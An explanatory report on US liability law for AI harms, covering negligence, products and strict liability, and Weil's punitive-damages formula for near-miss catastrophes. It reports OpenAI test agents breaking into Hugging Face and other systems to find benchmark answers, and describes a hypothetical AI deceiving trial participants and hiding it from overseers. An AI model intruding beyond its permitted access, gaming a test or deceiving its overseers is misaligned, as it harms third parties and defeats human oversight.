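# Liability for AI harms: who shares it as a goal, why industry resists it, and whether it is a no-regret measure

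## How the law makes people pay for harm

Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm. When an AI system injures someone, liability rules determine whether the cost falls on the company that built the system, the business that deployed it, the person who typed the instructions or the victim. In the United States, most of these rules belong to tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Lawsuits against AI companies, in tort and under other laws, have become common. In one week of October 2026, state attorneys general brought eight complaints against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and private plaintiffs brought five more, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

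Five constituencies, or groups with a shared stake in AI policy, care about the outcome of such cases. Consumer advocates want redress for people whom AI products have hurt. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, announced three suits against OpenAI that month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. AI ethics advocates concentrate on discrimination and other harms that automated decisions already cause, often to people with little power to object. People worried about catastrophe want developers to take disasters that could kill millions into account before one happens. Industry would pay, and cares how much, how predictably and for whose mistakes. A national security constituency worries about cyberattacks, weapons and foreign rivals. Similar worries motivated a push by senators of both parties for civil and criminal liability, which Law360 reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To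 Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Advocates focused on consumer protection, AI ethics and catastrophic risk often disagree about which dangers of AI deserve attention, but all three groups have reasons to want AI's makers to pay for harm. Liability is still contested, partly because the term covers several legal rules, and a group can support one and oppose another.

### Negligence

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). To prove negligence, a plaintiff must ordinarily show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and caused them damage by doing so (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023).

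The duty is usually one of reasonable care, and it does not depend on a contract. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so a bystander can sue as well as a customer. Breach means failing to take that care, and damage means an injury that the law recognises. Courts readily hear claims for bodily injury and damaged property but allow negligence claims for purely financial or emotional loss only in narrow circumstances. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a careless developer releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer, and the consumer has no negligence claim against anyone unless judges extend the law.

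To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could have anticipated that kind of injury. Proving that the AI system caused the harm is not enough, because the developer's carelessness must have caused it. If a model gives physically dangerous advice after its developer skipped a round of safety tests, the plaintiff still has to show that the tests would have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, considers this a serious obstacle because nobody can trace the fault through the model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan responds that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation when the ordinary rule would exclude a whole class of deserving plaintiffs, as they did in asbestos litigation.

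Defendants are already testing these elements. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer might also argue that a user who jailbreaks a model (tricks it past its safeguards) breaks the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that the developer would then have to prove who the user was and that a jailbreak took place, and possibly that its safeguards were good enough. Where the complaint concerns a model's own misbehaviour, Ramakrishnan found that developers argued they had taken reasonable precautions, and found none that had called the behaviour impossible to predict.

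### How much care is reasonable

The best-known answer comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and went down with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution when

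B < P × L

Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours, and so could not recover its full loss from the companies that had let the barge drift.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that maintains its customers' software. Each year there is a 2% chance that the agent will spread a fault to hospitals that never bought it, causing $200 million in injuries to patients. P × L is $4 million a year. Having an engineer approve every action that reaches an outside network would cost $1 million a year and cut the chance to 0.5%. Since $1 million is less than $4 million, a company that skips the review is negligent. (Economists usually compare the cost with the *reduction* in expected loss, here $3 million, and reach the same result.) Cutting the agent off from outside networks altogether would cost another $2 million a year but prevent only $1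 million in expected losses, so the company need not do it. If the accident happens despite the review, the patients bear their own losses.

Real cases don't fit the formula this neatly. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one modern economists use under his name, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that defining negligence by this formula is still debated. California's standard jury instruction has jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, without using a formula. A new general-purpose model may have no accident record from which to estimate P. B also includes more than money. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer could train a model so that nobody can use it to start a pandemic, but this would make it less useful for legitimate biology.

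### Products liability

A person injured by a defective product may have a claim without having to prove that anyone was careless. According to the Congressional Research Service, a plaintiff in a products liability case generally must prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* describes the field as a mixture of tort and contract law. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (Narayanan and Potkewitz, 2024) applies these three categories to AI. A corrupted copy of a sound model would have a manufacturing defect. Standing instructions that push a chatbot to please its user, even a delusional one, could be a design defect. A companion app sold without notice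 of its known dangers to children might have a warning defect.

Liability for design defects is closer to negligence than it sounds when lawyers describe all of this as strict liability, as they often do. Strict liability means liability whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that in 1998 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide judges, moved design defects to a comparison of risks and benefits. Plaintiffs may still gain a lighter burden of proof. Under one California instruction, once the plaintiff has shown that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

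All of this assumes that software is a product, which courts have not settled. If it is a service, ordinary negligence law applies. Ramakrishnan cites rulings on both sides. In 2023 a federal judge in California treated certain design features of social media platforms as products, while a state judge there held that the platforms were not products. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court decided that the Lyft ride-hailing app was a product. The same year, a federal trial judge in Florida held that a chatbot was a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. That ruling was preliminary, and the parties agreed to settle before any appeals court reviewed it. OpenAI has since told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

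*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and products liability already supply the basic tools for AI harms and should be adapted rather than replaced. Its examples, such as self-driving cars and automated medical equipment, resemble the goods for which judges developed products liability. A general-purpose model fits less well, because products liability covers only harm that comes through sale or commercial distribution. If thieves steal a model from a developer's servers, or the developer uses it only inside the company, there has been no sale. Ramakrishnan concludes that products liability can supplement negligence here but not replace it.

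### Who pays along the chain

Tort law treats AI systems as objects that cannot bear legal responsibility, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), so a plaintiff has to sue a person or company behind the system. California has passed a statute that bars defendants from claiming as a defense that the AI acted autonomously.

Some scholars would extend vicarious liability to AI. Under this rule, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Similarly, an AI system's developer or user would pay whenever the system did something that would be a tort if a person had done it. Ramakrishnan argues that this would leave two gaps. An agent that a customer sends to buy party supplies might defraud a stranger in an unrelated exchange, which falls outside the work it was given. And a model that anyone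 can download no longer acts on its developer's behalf once it is on someone else's computer.

Several companies often contribute to the same harm. One builds a model, another adapts it for a particular task and a third sells the result. The injured person may be able to sue all three, and states differ on how much each must pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer one 98%. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. That defendant may then try to recover $98,000 from the poorer one, but bears the loss if the poorer one has no money. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so if the poorer one has no money, the victim gets $1,000. Many states compromise by making a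 defendant liable for the whole amount only if its share of the fault is above a threshold, commonly 50% or 51%. Under Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, developers and deployers are each liable in proportion to their fault in discrimination cases under state law.

Jurors set those percentages, and they may find it hard to do so when a machine did the damage. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 Americans invented cases of AI harm, and about 36% put some of the blame on the AI system. When told that a system cannot bear legal fault, they often moved part of that blame to the victim or the user instead of the company deploying the system. This happened in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on the method of counting, and the participants were online volunteers, not a deliberating jury. But in a state where any fault on the victim's part bars recovery, even a small shift of blame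 to the victim could leave them with no compensation.

### What the payment is for

Economists call a cost that a transaction imposes on outsiders an externality. The hospital patients in the invented example neither built, bought nor used the software agent, so its price does not reflect the danger to them. Without liability, the $1 million review only costs the company money, apart from any effect on its reputation. Under negligence, a company that skips the review can expect to pay an average of $4 million a year in damages, so it has a financial reason to spend the $1 million. Weil makes this case for liability in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, and adds that liability works best for concentrated harms. For pollution, where each source does a little damage to many people, a tax may work better.

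The incentive weakens as the chance of having to pay falls. If only one patient in five wins compensation, the expected bill for carelessness drops to $800,000, and skipping the review becomes cheaper than doing it. Awards can also understate the harm. Weil notes that judgments for a death tend to be lower than the figures US regulators use, largely because courts leave out what the life was worth to the person who died.

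Damages thus serve two aims, compensation and deterrence, and an award can achieve one without the other. Compensation succeeds if the injured person receives roughly the amount of the loss, and deterrence succeeds if companies expect to pay for the risks they take. Weil can accept juries that estimate risk badly as long as their errors do not lean one way, because companies plan around the average award. But a plaintiff whose jury estimates too low is still undercompensated. Damages cannot fully achieve either aim when the harm exceeds what a company could pay, so Weil would add punitive damages, which are money on top of compensation, in smaller cases.

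### State law and federal override

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges made much of it case by case. A developer with customers across the country therefore faces many versions of the rules described above. Congress can override, or preempt, these rules when it acts under one of its constitutional powers, such as the power over interstate commerce. A federal statute can preempt state tort law expressly, in whole or in part. It can also do so by implication, if judges find that state law conflicts with the federal scheme or that Congress meant federal law alone to govern the field, so a law that sets safety standards for AI might block some lawsuits even if it never mentions them. To prevent this, legislators can add a savings clause, which says that the statute leaves state claims intact. Weil wants one in any new federal programme of AI regulation.

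Legislators can also keep tort law but shield particular defendants from it. Section 230, a federal statute of 1996, protects websites from most suits over what their users post, though *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected that protection for chatbots. A safe harbour protects defendants only if they meet certain conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes one for developers that volunteer for inspection by government-licensed private bodies. A developer that met the inspectors' heightened standard of care would be protected from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models, but not from claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. Someone hurt by such misuse could still sue the customer, who may be unable to pay.

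## Strict liability for AI developers

Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. In the hypothetical hospital example, a 0.5% chance each year of $200 million in injuries remains after the software company pays for the $1 million review. Patients bear that expected loss of $1 million a year. Strict liability would shift it to the company. The company would take the same precautions as under negligence, but it would also have to count this expected loss when deciding whether to sell the agent.

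American courts apply strict liability to a short list of activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. Some legal scholars want judges or legislators to add the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, to this list. In October 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reported growing interest in the idea after several incidents in which AI agents acted in ways their developers never intended.

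### Abnormally dangerous activities

The American Law Institute's Third Restatement, its most recent summary of tort law, sets two conditions for imposing strict liability on an activity. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Under the older Second Restatement, common use is only one of six factors, as Ramakrishnan notes, so a fairly common activity could still qualify. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, add that judges also consider how much good the activity does and are reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities.

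Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives two examples of strict liability: a pet tiger that bites off a neighbour's hand and a dynamite blast that throws rubble onto a bystander. The tiger's owner and the blaster must pay however careful they were, but only for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. Someone who trips over the sleeping tiger would have to prove negligence.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is separate from strict products liability, which requires a commercial sale and a defect. A construction firm that sets off dynamite pays for the damage even if the dynamite worked as intended and the firm sold nothing. Selling can even exempt a company from this rule, because courts have generally refused to apply it to those who sell a dangerous thing but do not use it themselves. Ramakrishnan cites *Burkett v. Freedom Arms*, a 1985 Oregon case about a gun, in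 which the court required the danger to come from the activity itself and not from someone's improper use. Once an AI developer sells a system for others to use, it would therefore be more likely to face products liability than liability for abnormally dangerous activities.

### Does frontier AI qualify?

Weil argues that it does, as does Porcaro (2026) in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* ("ultrahazardous" means abnormally dangerous). Both begin with the size of the risk. Weil notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies could not easily call such a risk unforeseeable. Porcaro, a law professor at Duke University, relies on a more modest danger, the growing ability of advanced models to break into computer systems. But Porcaro concedes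 that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, and a hacker may cause only financial loss or steal data.

The danger also varies between models and between the abilities of a single model. Ramakrishnan contrasts sending emails very efficiently, which nobody would call abnormally dangerous, with designing new pathogens. Supporters of strict liability can limit the rule to dangerous abilities, but someone has to decide which those are. Ramakrishnan asks how a court should classify a model that can attack power grids or water systems by itself, one that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and one that can find them only in simple code. These models differ mainly in how likely they are to lead to serious harm, which judges already weigh under negligence. A legislature could draw the line by statute, as Ramakrishnan accepts, but it would have to redraw the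 line as models improved.

Weil and Porcaro also need to show that the risk remains after reasonable care. Porcaro considers imperfect safeguards unavoidable in systems this complex. Henson (2024) argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that strict liability is justified because AI's creators admit they do not know what their technology can do. According to Weil, a developer could follow every best practice and still release a model that someone uses to shut down a city's power grid. Negligence law would then not examine the decision that mattered, which was to release the model at all. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car.

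Ramakrishnan thinks this underrates negligence. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In 1951 Lord Reid, a judge on Britain's highest court, wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. By the same reasoning, releasing a model could itself be negligent, and a developer that told a jury it had no way to prevent the model's dangerous behaviour would risk punitive damages. If Ramakrishnan is right, strict liability would add less than Weil expects. But a general-purpose model is not much like a drug or a cricket ground, and judges may prefer to leave such a large question to legislators.

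The requirement that the activity be uncommon may be the hardest to meet for long. Under the Third Restatement, common use rules out strict liability altogether. Van der Merwe and colleagues observed in 2024 that only a handful of firms developed frontier systems. But Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread, and quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's April 2026 prediction that Chinese open-source models would match his company's latest model at hacking within a year and a half. A plaintiff could reply that training a model that can attack a hospital's computers is uncommon even if using AI is common, but that argument works only while few companies can train such a model.

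The remaining objection is that AI does a great deal of good, much of it for people who pay its developers little or nothing. Suppose a chatbot feature that answers questions about medicine doses each year earns its developer $5 million, is worth another $20 million to users and their families, and leads to $10 million in injuries however carefully it is designed. Society gains $15 million overall. Under strict liability the developer loses $5 million and switches the feature off, whereas under negligence it keeps the feature and the injured people bear the $10 million.

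Weil, in contrast, expects strict liability to slow AI down only where the risks begin to rival the benefits, because customers who value a system will pay more for it. Where the benefits go to people other than the customers, Weil would have the government subsidise them with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not save the dosage feature, since the developer could take the money and switch the feature off anyway. Only a payment tied to that feature would help, and officials would need great expertise to set such payments for everything a general-purpose model can do. This is a good argument against strict liability for all harm from AI, but a weaker one against a rule limited to abilities such as designing pathogens, where developers would suppress fewer useful answers.

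### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A complaint later filed in court put the number of agents at about 700 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The agents were looking for data that would raise their scores on a test of hacking ability. The known loss was small. Porcaro wrote in late July that the data reported stolen so far consisted of answers to such a test. Hugging Face's own security systems detected and contained the attack, according to Vorys' *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Agent Escape and Attempted Intrusion of Hugging Face*. OpenAI took nearly a week after the breach to realise that its own agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

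Hugging Face was one of several victims. OpenAI has since admitted that its agents leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images, took over a German wiki and entered a non-public part of an Australian government health portal, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not take legal action for the time being. But a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026, alleging that the company had broken California's anti-hacking statute. LASST brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law and argues that it has a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. It wants a court order barring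 OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation, but no damages. OpenAI called the breach a serious incident but the lawsuit "completely without merit". The case appeared to be still pending in early December 2026, with no reported ruling.

A victory for LASST would not establish strict liability, because OpenAI's state of mind matters to the case. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI entered the systems "knowingly and without permission". LASST also alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST relies as well on California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy. The ban prevents OpenAI from using that defense, but LASST still has to prove the rest of its case.

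If Hugging Face changed its mind and sued OpenAI for its losses, and a court accepted that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, Hugging Face would not need to show that OpenAI did anything wrong. OpenAI could not argue that it had merely sold a dangerous tool, because it was running the agents itself. But the claim could still fail because stolen test answers are not physical harm. A negligence claim could fail for the same reason, since courts rarely allow those for purely financial loss.

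The breach is also weaker evidence of an unavoidable danger than it appears. Porcaro calls it a perfect example of why AI is ultrahazardous, but describes a model that OpenAI tested with few safeguards. LASST says OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers (automated filters) meant to stop high-risk hacking. If that is true, OpenAI left out an obvious precaution, and a plaintiff with a recoverable loss might win by proving ordinary carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that future plaintiffs should find it easier to show that a developer could have anticipated such an incident, now that one has happened.

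Proving what went wrong inside a developer's systems is expensive, but plaintiffs may be able to avoid that expense without strict liability. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, compares such cases to a self-driving car running a red light, where a court could infer fault from the event alone, without examining the underlying data. Ramakrishnan would turn this into a general rule for AI. If a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care. Either rule would give victims much of what they want from strict liability, but a developer that had been careful could still win.

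### Misuse, altered models and careless customers

No user told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but in other cases a person will intend the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a crypto wallet. If developers were strictly liable for every misuse, the model's developer would owe the victim the stolen money. Ramakrishnan expects virtually all courts to reject that result.

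A rule limited to abnormally dangerous abilities would exempt the programming tutor and might cover a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen. It would still conflict with the gun cases, where the danger came from misuse. Weil thinks AI is different because developers can build in safeguards against misuse, while nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder. This distinction is more convincing for pathogens than for hacking, because a model that finds flaws in software so that its owner can repair them can find the same flaws for a thief.

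Negligence would cover some misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues think AI companies' public warnings make serious misuse easier to foresee, though they expect states to disagree about this, as they have about gun makers. Weil worries about a developer that carries out all the standard tests before someone jailbreaks its model to run a massive internet scam. That developer would probably escape liability for negligence even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

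Open-weight models are an even harder case because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download a model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a bioweapon. Ramakrishnan objects that nobody can foresee all the ways strangers might change a general-purpose model, which also makes the risk hard to insure. Courts have had similar doubts about holding a manufacturer liable when another company builds its non-defective component into a defective product. In 2012 California's highest court refused to hold one such manufacturer liable, partly because it doubted manufacturers could insure against unknowable risks in other companies' products.

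Strict liability could therefore discourage open release altogether, a danger that Kahn also raises. A developer that gives its model away cannot raise the price to cover expected damages, as a company that sells access can. The loss of open models would also harm the public, since outside researchers use them to study safety and defenders use them to find weaknesses before attackers do. However, a developer cannot correct or withdraw a model after publishing it, which is a reason to make developers think hard before release.

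Victims may also struggle to find anyone to sue. *The Agents are Escaping* reports that ten days passed before anyone publicly identified the agents in the Hugging Face breach as OpenAI's, and raises the question of what would happen if an agent did not come from a major company. If a stranger runs an altered model on a private computer, the victim may never learn who did it or which model was involved, and no liability rule can solve that problem.

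Liability is easier to assign when a business customer ignores instructions. For example, a developer might license a diagnostic model to a hospital on condition that a doctor reviews every result. If the hospital skips the reviews and a patient dies after a wrong diagnosis, the hospital is negligent. Strict liability for all AI harms would make the developer pay too, but a rule limited to abnormal dangers probably would not, because a wrong diagnosis is an ordinary medical risk. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar case, in which a university carelessly retrains a medical model, and would hold the developer liable only if it had reason to suspect that the university would be careless.

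Others would spread the cost more widely. Lior thinks frontier developers are often in the best position to bear the main responsibility, but companies that host or deploy a model should bear a share if their choices contribute to the harm. Porcaro suggests making the host and the user of an advanced model jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from either. Kahn warns that strict liability might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses, perhaps because a developer that has to pay for a hospital's mistakes would rather run the diagnostic service itself.

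### Gap-filler or centrepiece

How much AI governance needs to rely on strict liability depends on what other rules exist. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. They see lawsuits as a stopgap until legislators set safety standards, and as a useful supplement afterwards. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should be the main tool, with regulation and subsidies covering what it misses.

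They agree that AI companies know more about their models than government agencies do, and Weil concludes from this that agencies should not decide which precautions are worth taking. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so nobody can write a list of rules that would ensure it. Companies that expect to pay for accidents would adopt the obviously worthwhile precautions without being required to. Strict liability would also reward them for finding safety measures that no regulator had thought to require, and courts would no longer have to work out what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

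Van der Merwe and colleagues have less faith in the judgment of companies and courts. A company responds to the threat of damages according to its own estimate of the risk, so the firms most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger. Regulators could make every firm take certain precautions, whatever it believed about the risk. Judges and juries may lack the expertise to decide what care a developer should have taken, or even whether an AI system caused an injury, and the experts who could advise them often have close ties to the industry. Under strict liability, courts would no longer have to decide what care was required, but they would still have to decide what caused the injury. To counter overconfidence, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, which would give a more cautious firm, the insurer, a say before a model is released.

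OpenAI took nearly a week to discover what its own agents had done in the Hugging Face breach, so developers may know less about their systems in practice than Weil assumes. A company that expected to pay damages for such attacks would have had more reason to watch its agents closely. But Ramakrishnan warns that lawsuits can make companies reluctant to investigate risks, because a plaintiff can use the resulting records against them. Strict liability would solve only part of this problem, since proof that a company knew of a danger could still expose it to punitive damages.

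Courts are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that most cases settle before a judge can write an opinion for others to follow. Weil agrees that judges may take too long and wants legislators to enact strict liability in advance. Companies respond to what they expect to pay, so a clear statute could change their behaviour before anyone wins a case. Both sides want early legislation, but Weil wants it to settle who pays, while van der Merwe and colleagues want it to also set safety requirements.

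Some harms would never reach a court under either approach to liability. Both Weil and van der Merwe et al. accept that tort law can do little about AI-driven election interference, where no individual has suffered the kind of injury that supports a claim. Weil adds harms that arise indirectly through competition. If one company's open release helps rivals catch up, and a third company then rushes out a dangerous model, the victims could not plausibly sue the first company.

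Other harms would be too large for any court to put right. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence it has some reason, because a jury might accept the safer choice as reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues would rely on regulation to prevent disasters of this size. Weil would instead use punitive damages to charge companies for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

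## Punitive damages for catastrophes too large to insure

The threat of damages gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but only up to the amount it can pay. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and a model that could do $200 billion in damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Compared with the basic programme, the comprehensive one costs another $190 million and prevents $1.8 billion in expected damage. But the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so the same improvement saves it just $45 million in expected payments, and under strict liability it would choose the basic programme.

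Lawyers call such a developer judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay what a court orders, so the prospect of being sued does not fully deter it. It creates an uninsurable risk, a risk of harm so large that nobody could in practice collect an award for it. On AXRP, Weil included three kinds of harm in this category. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue. A lesser disaster might leave survivors but no working courts. Even with the courts intact, damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss among the classic conditions for insuring anything.

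A company can therefore expect to profit from a gamble whose expected harm to everyone else exceeds the company's gain. Weil imagined a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, roughly the value US regulators put on an American life, the expected harm is $80 billion.

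*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging companies for such risks before a catastrophe happens. The charge would follow a near miss, or warning shot, meaning a harm small enough to be compensated that could have been far worse. The company would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

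### From undetected harm to unrealised harm

The proposal extends an older economic theory. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued that if the aim is deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when a wrongdoer has a significant chance of escaping liability. If H is the harm and p is the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay for it, total damages should be

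D = H / p

Suppose a factory's chemical leaks each do $100,000 of damage, but the victims trace only one leak in four to the factory. If the factory pays $100,000 for each traced leak, it pays an average of $25,000 per leak. If it pays $400,000 for each traced leak, of which $300,000 is punitive, the average payment equals the harm. The multiplier is 1/p, where p is the chance that a leak is traced to the factory. It depends only on that chance, not on the owner's wealth or conduct.

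The multiplier fails if a court applies it directly to extinction, because p is zero and no award could make up for that. Weil instead attaches the damages to an event that leaves the courts working. The factory's extra damages cover leaks that happened but never led to a lawsuit, while an AI company's would cover a catastrophe that never happened. The economic logic is the same, since in both cases compensation alone would charge the company less than the average harm its conduct causes. But the AI company can object that the court is punishing it for something that did not happen.

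Weil's usual illustration is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. In Weil's Lawfare version, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 in harm. The system deceived or coerced people for the sake of one trial, and its developer could not have been confident that it would never do something similar on a much larger scale. If the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm was $2 billion. Each participant would then receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Most of this would be a windfall, since the purpose is to deter the company. Weil has suggested diverting part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

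### The formula

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's share of the punitive damages:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the total uninsurable harm expected from the defendant's conduct, such as the $2 billion in the clinical trial. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the same conduct. A plaintiff who suffered a hundredth of the compensable harm therefore starts with a hundredth of N.

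The last fraction adjusts this share according to how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe. EP is an elasticity, the percentage by which the uninsurable risk falls when precautions reduce the expected injury by 1%. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. EA is the average of this elasticity across all compensable harms.

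Suppose that half of the $10 million in injuries came from the system's deception and half from a simple arithmetic error in the doses. Preventing the deception would do a lot to prevent a catastrophe (an elasticity of 1), while correcting the arithmetic would do little (0.2), so the average elasticity is 0.6. The deceived participants would share about $1.67 billion in punitive damages and the victims of the arithmetic error about $330 million. The developer would therefore pay more for the failure that contributes more to the risk of catastrophe.

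However, this adjustment only divides the money between plaintiffs. If arithmetic errors caused all the injuries, EP would equal EA, the fraction would be 1 and the plaintiffs would still collect the full $2 billion, even though preventing their injuries would have done little to prevent a catastrophe. Weil wants punitive damages only for harms correlated with uninsurable risks, but the formula does not exclude other cases, so a court would have to exclude them before using it.

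CT is also ambiguous. Weil defines it as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. Suppose the clinical trial had a 50% chance of going wrong. The expected compensable harm was then $5 million, half of the actual $10 million, and using this figure doubles the total award to $4 billion. The developer had an even chance of paying that award, so its average payment is $2 billion, which equals the expected harm. If the jury uses the actual $10 million instead, the award is $2 billion and the average payment is only $1 billion. Weil wants companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. Using expected harm achieves this because it builds Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier into the formula. The Lawfare figures leave the multiplier out, so they would be right only if the accident had been certain.

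With the multiplier, the scheme would work well for Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer. Suppose a near miss has a 50% chance of happening whichever safety programme the developer chooses. After a near miss, the developer would owe $4 billion with the basic programme, $2 billion with the advanced one and $400 million with the comprehensive one. Its expected costs, including the programme itself, would be about $2 billion, $1.05 billion and $400 million respectively. It would choose the comprehensive programme, and it could afford any of the three awards.

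### When nobody can pay the punitive award

The most dangerous AI systems could lead to much larger awards. Weil's example on AXRP was an accident involving a system that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. The table values each life at $10 million and assumes the accident had a 50% chance of happening.

| Risk | Expected deaths | Expected harm | Punitive award after a near miss |
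|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a million people | 100 | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Human extinction | 8,000 | $80 billion | $160 billion |
| Both | 8,100 | $81 billion | $162 billion |

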